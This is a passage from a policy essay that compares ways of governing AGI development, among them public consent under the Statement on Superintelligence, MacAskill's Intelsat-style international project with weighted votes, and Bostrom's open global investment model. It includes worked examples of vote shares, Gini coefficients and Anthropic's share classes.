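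Beijing has more often spoken in favour of UN involvement in AI, and its foreign ministry asked for cooperation after Amodei's essay. But the assembly would need Chinese members, and the Chinese government could stop organizers from recruiting them or make them afraid to speak freely. Without them, the assembly would leave out a sixth of humanity. It could also look like a Western project to slow China down, and Tang's position as Taiwan's cyber ambassador would make that impression harder to avoid.

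The two governments can agree on limits when they see a shared danger. In November 2024 they agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times. That agreement left each side free to develop any model it liked, while a slowdown would require both to give something up. The political analyst Ian Bremmer writes in GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026) that they discussed a direct channel on AI at their September 2026 summit, but that neither was willing to slow down. An assembly would probably be most useful if the two sides had already begun to negotiate, because it could then propose limits that neither side had written.

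### The Statement on Superintelligence and public buy-in

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the American non-profit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include Bengio and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

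This reverses what happens when the public does nothing. At present, AI companies can keep building more capable systems unless a government stops them, so people who object have to organize. Under the statement's ban, the companies would have to wait until enough people agreed, and a public that was divided, badly informed or never asked would not have given its consent.

The statement does not define public buy-in or name anyone to judge whether it exists. A favourable poll would be the easiest evidence to produce but the weakest, because opinions about AI shift with the wording of a question and with the news, and a company with a billion users could influence the result. Buy-in would mean more if people had heard the arguments and knew what they were approving, as members of a citizens' assembly would. But even a perfectly random assembly of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10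 percentage points, and its members have no authority to consent for people who never chose them. A parliamentary vote or referendum in each country could supply that authority after an assembly had examined the question.

It matters even more whose buy-in counts. Sixty per cent of US residents would be about 205 million people, or 2.5% of humanity. Their approval might satisfy Congress, but superintelligence could endanger everyone, so by the all-affected principle the relevant public is the whole world. A simple world majority would be a low standard for an irreversible decision, because it could expose up to half of humanity to a danger they had rejected. Requiring every country to agree would let one government block the project forever, along with any cures that might save the patient in Lima. A large majority of people worldwide, with majority support in every major region, would be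 a reasonable compromise, though it would still require free votes in countries that don't hold them.

People would also need to know the terms on which superintelligence would be built. The programmer in Manila might approve of it only if a treaty guaranteed her an income. The patient in Nairobi might first want protection for his hospital, and both might want to know who would control the system. Requiring their consent would give them bargaining power, which few of the arrangements for consulting the public do. But their refusal would have an effect only if a ban were already in force, and the US and Chinese governments are best placed to impose one.

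## An international AGI project with votes weighted by investment

Governments that don't trust each other to hold off on building AGI could build it together. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a joint project of the United States and eight allies, in which countries would vote according to how much they invested. His model is Intelsat, the international organization that set up the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. The member governments would own the project, whereas a world citizens' assembly could only advise it.

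### How Intelsat shared out votes

In 1961 President John F. Kennedy announced plans for a global satellite system, hoping for a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race. The telephone company AT&T planned its own system, which would probably have served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build the global system with other nations. Within a month, officials decided to leave the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, gives two of the officials' reasons: the Soviet Union might have stalled talks at the UN, and poorer countries would probably have wanted one vote per country.

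Intelsat's members paid for the satellites, shared the returns and voted in proportion to quotas that reflected their expected use of the system. The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gives the United States a quota of 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. (MacAskill and Hadshar put the American share at 60.1%, which looks like a slip.) Countries that joined later could take at most 17% of the total, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore never fall below 50.6%, so the United States could always win a simple majority vote.

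Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets and launches, had a higher threshold of at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. The United States, as the largest member, therefore had a veto but also needed 12.5 votes from its partners. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members could not settle certain of these matters within 60 days, the 12.5 votes fell to 8.5, exactly what those three countries held, so European governments could delay the United States but not block it permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

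These terms were temporary. The permanent *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) took effect in 1973. Under it, a board with weighted votes managed the system, and the United States could have no more than 40% of those votes, however much it used the satellites. The agreement also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, though on general policy the assembly could only give views and recommendations.

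### Why Intelsat might suit AGI

People who want governments to build AGI often point to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat is also a useful precedent because AGI, like satellites, would be mainly a commercial technology with great strategic importance. The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it gained influence and goodwill by sharing one. Intelsat also moved quickly. It was founded two years after Congress passed the law behind it, launched a satellite the next year, and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

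Intelsat also changed the technology. AT&T favoured satellites that moved across the sky and needed expensive ground stations. Intelsat chose satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which made it easier to reach poor countries. Those countries had no part in the original negotiations, but they got better service than the market would probably have offered. MacAskill and Hadshar hope an AGI project could similarly favour safe and useful kinds of AI.

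The comparison is weakest on what happens after the temporary terms end. In 1964, European governments expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so they accepted little influence at first in return for a promise to renegotiate. MacAskill's draft treaty for AGI makes a similar promise, with permanent terms due within five years of the first AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. But AGI might greatly increase the American lead, which would weaken the allies' bargaining position. They have more leverage now than they had over satellites, because a Dutch company, ASML, makes machines that the most advanced chips require. They would be wise to use that leverage to get good permanent terms before the project starts.

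### The plan for an "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill sets out the plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as work in progress and does not intend to develop further. The founders would be the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and four countries important to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan makes most of those chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chances that China will join later. Taiwan and China could both buy shares as ordinary members.

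| Holder | Share of equity | Does it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Reserve for countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Buyers, in stages | 23% | Countries do, companies and individuals don't |

Members would agree not to train models above a set amount of computing power without the project's permission. A country outside the project would be in good standing if it kept to the same limit and did not attack any member. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants the project to get so far ahead that it could stop for a few months at a dangerous moment.

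Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes. Major decisions include which company to hire, what limits to put on the AI's constitution, when to deploy a model and whether to amend the treaty. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

The list does not include decisions about when to train the next model or how capable to make it. The United States could make those decisions alone, but only within a policy on the safety measures required as models improve, which the members would first have to approve by two-thirds of votes.

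### Working out the votes

With 52% of the votes, the United States would win any ordinary vote even if every other country opposed it. It could also block any major decision, because the other countries together would have only 48%.

The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote to pass a major decision. All nine founders together have 67%, just above the required 66.7%. If one ally with more than a third of a percentage point voted no, the other founders would need support from countries that had bought shares. Any four allies could also block a decision, whatever share of the vote supported it, because the remaining five founders would be too few to pass it.

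Countries outside the founding group would have much less power. Even if they bought all the shares on sale and the reserve also carried votes, they would have 33% of the votes, a third of a percentage point less than they would need to block a major decision. If the founders agreed, they could outvote the rest of the world on everything.

These figures assume that every share carries a vote. Companies' shares do not, so the American percentage of the votes would rise as companies bought in. The reserve might not carry votes either, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

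| Who buys the 23% | Does the reserve vote? | US share of votes | All founders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | 100% |

In the third case, only 77 of every 100 shares vote, and the United States has 52 of them. That gives it two-thirds of the votes by itself, so the only remaining check is the rule that six founders must agree. If the reserve has no votes, the United States reaches two-thirds once companies buy 12 of the 23 points on sale.

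The project could even start in this position. It would sell the 23% in stages, and if unsold shares carried no votes, the United States would begin with at least 67.5% of the votes while the project was choosing its company and the principles for its AI.

The founders' rule is therefore essential, but the draft treaty leaves it out and requires only two-thirds of the votes. This is probably an oversight, since MacAskill's main text includes the rule as a limit on American power. Under the draft as written, the United States could become able to amend the treaty alone. The simplest fix would be to restore the rule and cap the American vote at 52%, whoever buys the other shares. Intelsat's permanent agreement set a cap of this kind.

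### Kill switches and divided weights

Votes would be worthless if the United States seized the project once it had AGI. To guard against this, MacAskill would put half of the data centres in other founding countries and give the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders. Six of the nine would have to cooperate to decrypt them.

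One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the decryption key on a curve. Just as two points determine a straight line, six points determine this more complicated curve. Each founder would receive one point. Any six founders could reconstruct the curve and find the key, but five would learn nothing about the key.

Encrypting the weights protects a model better in storage than in use, because computers normally need the decrypted weights to run it. Someone who controlled the building might be able to copy them then. American soldiers might also keep a data centre running by disconnecting it from its foreign kill switches, unless the chips were built to stop when permission from abroad expired.

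The plan does not specify whether one leader could use a kill switch alone. If one could, each founder would have a veto over running the AI and could threaten to use it in an unrelated dispute. Requiring six leaders to act together would prevent that, but the switches would be useless if three other founders sided with the United States. MacAskill concedes that the United States might reject the switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

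### What countries outside the project would get

Half of the 10% reserve would go to countries in equal shares and the other half in proportion to population. If every UN member except the nine founders shared it, it would be divided among 184 countries with about 7.5 billion people.

| Country | Population | Equal part | Population part | Total share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.47 billion | 0.03% | 0.98% | 1.0% |
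| Philippines | 117 million | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| Kenya | 58 million | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.07% |

India has about 18% of the world's people but would get 1% of the equity. The United States would have about 220 times as much equity per person. Even if India's reserve shares carried votes, they would not give it a seat on the project's board, because only countries that supply more than 1% of the investment get one.

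India could probably afford to buy more shares. Kenya could not buy many, because 1% of a project that spent $1 trillion would cost $10 billion, more than a quarter of the Kenyan government's yearly budget. The reserve would provide little income unless the project became enormously profitable. If the project made a yearly profit of $1 trillion, the Philippines would get about $9 per person, which would not replace the income the programmer in Manila lost when clients left.

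Countries in good standing would also get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and promises that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that lost that standing would be excluded from AI-related trade, which could threaten their people's subsistence if AI did most of the world's work by then.

The project itself would decide who was in good standing. This is a major decision, but the founders could make it without any outside votes, and the draft treaty has no court where a country could appeal. Kenya would therefore depend on the founders' goodwill, much as the subjects of Shue's benevolent dictator depend on hers. For the patient in Nairobi, the plan's main benefit would be better control over which models hackers could obtain, but he would have no way to make the founders maintain that control.

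### Why MacAskill accepts an unjust founding group

The nine founders have about 760 million people, 9% of humanity. MacAskill admits that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to keep a single country from making all the decisions. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), giving allies influence over only a few decisions should make the plan acceptable to Washington and prevent it from becoming too slow.

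The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. If it refused, the allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China. MacAskill suggests that the allies agree on terms among themselves before approaching Washington, which would make such threats more credible. He thinks American leaders are much more likely to join if they expect AI to start improving itself very quickly, but he considers it more likely that they will see AI as more like electricity or the internet.

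That kind of rapid self-improvement also makes the project's voting rules important. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that it could make the first AGI project so powerful that the project became the world's government in practice. If one member of a coalition then turned authoritarian, the others could resist, whereas a project run by one government would lack this protection. This is the best argument for involving the allies, but it fails if they have only 15% of the equity and a promise.

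If the project became a world government, it would make rules for people in every country, so they would all have a claim to a say under both the all-affected and the all-subjected principle. Forethought still gives several reasons for limiting the project to democracies. The United States is unlikely to give up as much power as including everyone would require, and insisting that it do so might lead to a purely American project. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. But people who want a strong leader at home may not want a foreign one to control AGI.

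Another argument is based on how many people have representation. Moving from one ruler to a coalition of several hundred million people multiplies that number by several hundred million, while extending representation to the whole world multiplies it by only about ten more. Most of the gain in moral diversity therefore comes from the first step. But by the same reasoning, taking the vote away from nine-tenths of the coalition's own citizens would be a small loss, and those citizens would be unlikely to agree. The argument is about how good the project's decisions would be, not whether it has the right to make them.

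Forethought also rejects giving each country one vote, because around 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. That objection is fair, but it also applies to a 220-fold advantage for Americans over Indians. A better reason for fixing each country's share in advance is that if votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens, just as an AI voter could by copying itself.

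### Objections from critics

A coalition that hurries towards AGI might cause the disaster it wants to prevent. *The Hopium Wars* calls a related strategy, in which democracies scale up AI quickly, stay ahead of their rivals and then offer them a share of the benefits, "a suicide race". Unlike that strategy, MacAskill's plan bans rival projects among its members and aims to slow down near the end. But it would also speed AI up at first, and he says he would gladly accept earlier AGI in exchange for more control over it. That exchange makes sense only if the lead is large and the project stops when it should. China could respond to much larger American-led training runs by expanding its own, and the United States, which would decide the pace, might then be unwilling to stop.

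In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) doubts that governments could set up such a project in time or pay for it. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The eight allies' 15% share of that would be $150 billion, and their share of a run ten times larger would be $1.5 trillion. Bostrom adds that AI companies would probably rather run their own projects than work under contract, and that an international project doesn't by itself prevent rivals. The Soviet Union set up a competing satellite network, Intersputnik, in 1971. It stayed small, but China is a much stronger competitor in AI than the Soviet Union was in communications satellites.

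Another worry is that the five English-speaking founders would rule everyone else. A major decision needs six founders, so these five could not pass one by themselves. They would still decide everything else, since the United States can do that without the other four.

### A US project, regulated companies or a UN project

MacAskill compares his plan with three alternatives and tentatively prefers it to all of them.

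| Alternative | Its advantages over the coalition | The coalition's advantages over it |
|---|---|---|
| A US government project | Less bureaucracy and fewer people who could leak secrets | Limits on one country's power, more legitimacy and a better chance of shared benefits |
| Private companies under regulation | Less concentrated power and more innovation | Less racing, more time for safety and perhaps better security |
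| A UN project | More legitimacy and a better chance of including China | More feasible, with fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and no deadlock in the Security Council |

The coalition has a real but modest advantage over a purely American project. Bostrom points out that a US project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership and influence. MacAskill's coalition would exclude about 91%, or somewhat less if other countries bought shares. More importantly, four allies could stop the United States from giving AGI a constitution that made it loyal to one country or one person.

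It is less clear that the project would be better than regulated companies. Competing companies can check each other, and governments can regulate them from outside, while a government-owned monopoly would have to regulate itself. Concentrated power is one of MacAskill's main doubts about his own plan. He has also become more hesitant since he first wrote it, partly because he now thinks companies may have commercial reasons to make their AI safe. But competition might not last, and if one company pulled far ahead, its chief executive could have as much power as the project would, with no allied governments to object.

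A UN project would most help the people the other arrangements leave out, especially if it gave weight to population, but it is also the least likely to happen. Bostrom doubts that existing powers would support or fund it, and thinks it would be very hard to keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries. The United States even voted against a UN panel that only summarizes research. A UN body could still have a smaller role in MacAskill's plan, such as deciding whether a country was in good standing. Kenya would then have some protection against losing its benefits, and the founders would keep control of the AI.

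## Open global investment: a say through owning shares

Only governments could vote in MacAskill's AGI project, but a private company could sell voting shares to anyone with money to invest. Bostrom calls this open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI, investors anywhere could own part of them, and the government of the country where a company was based would set its safety rules. Much of this already happens, since people all over the world own shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet. Bostrom is not strongly convinced of the idea and mainly wants people to compare it with other models before they choose a government project.

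### How the plan would work

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary American company, AGI Corp, that sells shares on the stock market. Ordinary people, pension funds, charities and foreign governments could buy them. Even rivals such as China could invest, though perhaps no single country could hold more than 20%. The board would meet more often than most boards and have more resources to oversee the managers.

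Investors would need some assurance that the US government would not seize a company that had become enormously valuable. American leaders would promise not to nationalize it, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell, and would put these promises into laws and treaties if they could. The company could also build data centres abroad. As in MacAskill's plan, other countries might have a way to switch off the American data centres. Each country would hold a digital key and send regular signals, and the data centres would stop if too few signals arrived.

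In the single-company version, governments would help AGI Corp get far ahead by subsidizing it, limiting its competitors' access to chips and exempting it from antitrust law. A large lead would make it easier to pause for safety, while competition between several companies would leave each with less power. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions.

| Who | What they could do | Main limit |
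|---|---|---|
| The company | Choose what to build, whom to sell it to and which uses to forbid | The host government's rules, and competition if there is any |
| The host government | Set safety standards, block products, halt work on better models, buy shares | Its promises not to seize the company |
| Other governments | Buy shares, regulate AI sold in their countries, press the host government, seize local data centres as a last resort | No authority over what the company does elsewhere |
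| Citizens | Buy shares, boycott products, refuse to work for the company, lobby their own governments | Their money, and where they can vote |

Both the company and the host government would have to accept a model before its release. Bostrom considers this safer than a government project, where only the government would have to agree. But the second veto adds safety only if the company and the government sometimes disagree. The plan makes disagreement less likely, because it relies on influential people owning shares so that they will defend the company against seizure. A senator who would lose money if the government took over AGI Corp would also lose money if a regulator delayed its next model. A commenter on Bostrom's paper raised the same concern about people who worry about AI safety and invest in AI companies, since lobbying for strict rules could cost them a lot of money.

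### Why Bostrom trusts property more than treaties

The United States has broken agreements even with its closest partners. In 1943 and 1944, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that their countries would cooperate fully on atomic energy after the war. Congress ended that cooperation in 1946, after the bomb had been built, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. As Bostrom points out, Congress can override any treaty in American law by passing a later statute. Property has stronger constitutional protection, and even foreign shareholders can sue in American courts if the government takes their shares without fair compensation.

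These rules protect an investor's money much better than her vote. A US government committee reviews foreign investment in sensitive companies and can limit foreigners' voting rights and access to information without taking their shares. In a national security crisis, the government can also freeze foreigners' assets.

Compensation cannot replace a say, either. In the 1870s the US army seized the Black Hills of South Dakota, which a treaty had guaranteed to the Sioux. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government owed them about $100 million. They have refused the money, now worth around $2 billion with interest, because they want the land. A government that had bought shares in AGI Corp to influence how the company developed AI might likewise not accept money in place of that influence.

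### The fairness argument

Citizens have equal votes, unlike shareholders, so a government project sounds fairer than a company. Bostrom replies that the equality in an American project would cover only Americans, whereas anyone with enough money and access to a broker could buy a company's shares.

To compare the two, Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. It is calculated from a graph of the share of the total owned by the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20%, and so on. The graph is a straight diagonal line if everyone owns the same amount, and inequality makes it sag below that line. The Gini coefficient is 1 − 2*B*, where *B* is the area under the graph.

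Americans are 4.2% of humanity. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the graph would stay at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rise in a straight line to 1. The area under it would be a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so *B* would be 0.021 and the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

The coefficient for the world's wealth is about 0.89. Shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares but only about 35% of all wealth. No standard database measures share ownership worldwide precisely, so Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure, share ownership is very unequal, but slightly less so than ownership of a project belonging to all Americans would be.

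The calculation is generous to the government project because it assumes Americans would really control it. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice-President Harry Truman was not told about it until Roosevelt died.

### What the Gini coefficient leaves out

Bostrom's estimate for shares may be too low, because many people own none. If a fraction *f* of humanity owns shares and the coefficient among those owners is *g*, the coefficient for everyone is:

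Gini = 1 − *f* × (1 − *g*)

For the American project, *f* is 0.042 and *g* is 0. If a fifth of humanity owned shares, directly or through a pension, open investment would score better than the American project only if *g* were below 0.79. If a tenth owned shares, *g* would have to be below 0.58. Shareholdings are very unequal, so either could score better.

The score is also a poor measure of how much people at the bottom own. A coefficient of 0.91 could describe a world in which 9% of people have equal stakes and the rest have nothing, or one in which the richest 1% own 92% of the shares and everyone else, including the patient in Nairobi, has an equal part of the remaining 8%. MacAskill's nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population, so a project their citizens owned equally would also score 0.91.

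Bostrom adds that taxes on AI profits would spread the gains to many people who own no shares. This would help people in countries where shareholders live and pay tax. But he concedes elsewhere in the paper that corporate taxes go mainly to the country where the company is incorporated, so much of this money would go to the same 4.2% of humanity.

Most importantly, the coefficient measures stakes rather than votes, and many people own shares through funds, whose managers usually cast the votes. Three American firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Bostrom compares fund managers to elected politicians, since savers choose where to put their money. But savers cannot vote a manager out, and a person with ten times as much money has ten times as much weight.

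### How 1% of the shares could cast 85% of the votes

The gap between stakes and votes can be much wider when a company issues several classes of shares. Bostrom imagines class A shares with one vote each, class B with 10 and class C with 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy class A. Classes B and C might be limited to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and class C could go to the founders and other key parties.

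Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and does not say how many shares each class would have. If AGI Corp had 1,000 shares, with 900 in class A, 90 in class B and 10 in class C, the votes would be as follows.

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Part of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1 | 900 | 7.6% |
| B | 90 | 10 | 900 | 7.6% |
| C | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 84.7% |

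The owners of six class C shares would have 6,000 of the 11,800 votes, enough to outvote everyone else combined. If 1,000 people each owned one share and all shares earned the same profit, the Gini coefficient would be 0 for profits and 0.90 for votes.

Concentrating votes this way could help founders who care about safety resist investors who want a quicker release, and the prospect of class B shares might persuade a country to accept safety rules. But the same shares would protect reckless founders equally well. Bostrom would ideally spread both profits and votes widely, which would rule out a split like the one in the table.

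### Who owned the leading AI companies in 2026

When Bostrom wrote the paper in 2025, Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded, though each was controlled by a few insiders, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November. OpenAI announced in June that it had confidentially filed to go public but that "it may be a while", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Sam Altman has since linked the sale to safety. For now, most people can own part of OpenAI only indirectly, for example through shares in Microsoft, which held about 27% of it in October 2025.

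Anthropic's share sale was the largest in history. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share and valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, Amazon and Google each owned more than $100 billion of Anthropic, or at least 9%. Six technology companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

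Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that the company set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for ordinary investors. But individuals could buy at the offering price in only 15 countries, which are listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO country-wise broker list across markets*. All 15 are rich, and together they have about a tenth of the world's population. India, the Philippines, Kenya and Peru were not among them.

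People elsewhere could buy once trading began, if they had a broker who dealt in American shares, but by then the price had risen. The shares opened at $111.50 and ended the first day at $97.17, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic, Claude Maker, Goes Public After Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). A German who bought at the offering price had gained 17% by the close, while someone in Manila who bought at the opening had lost 13%.

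None of these buyers got much of a say. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes Anthropic's five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the votes on general matters |
| F | The seven founders, through a company | No | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
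| N | Business partners | Yes | None on general matters |
| E | Other employees | No | Only on limited matters |

The seven founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1% of the votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four of them can settle any general vote. Each founder also has about 1.6% through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which brings their combined share of the votes to about 61%. If individual investors bought all the shares set aside for them, they got only about 1.3% of the votes.

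The trust is closer to what Bostrom hoped for, because its trustees have no financial interest in the company and must consider humanity's long-term benefit. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, but they elect a majority of the board. This could protect the public if the trustees are willing to use their power. However, the public does not elect them, so the arrangement relies on their judgment, much as earlier ones relied on the founders'.

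### Shareholders' motives when a disaster is possible

A shareholder normally cannot lose more than the price of her shares, however much damage the company does. Suppose a company worth $1.1 trillion is deciding whether to release a model that has a 90% chance of earning it $500 billion and a 10% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. If the damage occurs, the company goes bankrupt and its shareholders lose $1.1 trillion. On average, releasing the model gains the shareholders $340 billion but loses the world $50 billion. Shareholders who care only about money should therefore vote to release it, even though it does more harm than good on average.

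The usual remedy is to make companies pay for the damage they cause, but no company could pay $5 trillion. One commenter on Bostrom's paper suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, as governments do for some other risks. Insurers would charge more to cover dangerous models, so companies would have to account for possible harm in advance. Another commenter compared AI companies to tobacco and oil companies, whose pursuit of profit led them to act against the public interest. Bostrom answered that officials and charity executives also abuse their positions, and that governments could ban harmful ways of making money under open investment, as they could under any other governance model.

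Extinction is different because it would kill the shareholders too. For this kind of reason, Bostrom expects the owners of an AGI company to care about more than dividends. But people disagree greatly about how much risk is worth taking. In a reply to a reader who opposed building AGI at all, Bostrom argued that it could raise a person's life expectancy even if the chance of success were quite small. Someone with 40 years left who accepted a 10% chance of living for 1,000 years and a 90% chance of dying at once would have a life expectancy of 100 years, though Bostrom noted that such a calculation leaves out a great deal. The reader would have refused to build AGI even at odds of 99 to 1 in humanity's favour, and thought nobody should take such a risk for other people without asking them.

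A shareholder vote could not settle this dispute fairly, because it would count only investors in AGI, who are probably more hopeful about it than most people, and would give the richest of them the most votes. Bostrom excludes the question of whether to build AGI from the model, so the public would have to decide it through the host government.

Open investment would also make early investors in AI very rich. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected to this in a comment on Bostrom's paper. He had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he feared increasing the risk of catastrophe. The company is now worth over a thousand times as much, though early investors have gained less because it has since issued many new shares. Dai added that he would have had no vote, since the manager of a special investment fund would have held the voting rights. Bostrom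 replied that governments should be reluctant to confiscate money from people who invested under the existing rules. They could still tax the largest incomes more heavily, for instance by adding 10 percentage points to the rate above $1 trillion.

These owners might also be hard to replace. Bostrom intends the model to last only until superintelligence arrives, when people may need quite different institutions. But a company that had built AGI under strong legal protection could be powerful enough to stop governments from changing the arrangement.

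### People with nothing to invest

Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person, but asks "compared to what?" They would probably have even less in an American government project or a private company, and a UN project that included everyone is unlikely. This is a fair reply to someone who favours a national project, but a less convincing defence of open investment itself, because the patient in Nairobi who cannot afford shares has no more say than if owning them were forbidden.

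The programmer in Manila could buy a few shares. If she put $1,000 into Anthropic and its value rose tenfold, she would have $10,000, which might support her for a year or so after her clients left. But a fall in the share price could wipe out her savings just when she needed them.

Governments, pension funds and charities could also buy shares for people who have no money, and let those people vote on how to use the influence the shares bring. But if a Philippine public fund had spent $1 billion on Anthropic's shares at the offering price, it would have got less than 0.1% of the votes on general matters, and its holding would have been worth less than $9 per Filipino.

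Bostrom considers a more hopeful possibility, in which AGI eventually gives people access to the resources of other galaxies. If one investor owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone alive could have about ten solar systems. Bostrom doubts that anyone should rely on this, since such riches may never arrive and rich people's behaviour may change. In Shue's terms, such a donation would be a gift and not a right, because nobody could demand it.

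A small shareholding can still be useful in court. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Delaware law, which governs the company, lets shareholders of a listed company sue over this duty if together they own at least $2 million of its shares. People who are affected but own no shares cannot sue under this rule. Kenya's government could easily afford $2 million, so it could ask a judge whether Anthropic's directors had considered the danger to hospitals in Nairobi. It would probably lose if they had considered the danger and accepted it, because the law gives well-informed directors without a conflict of interest wide freedom to choose.
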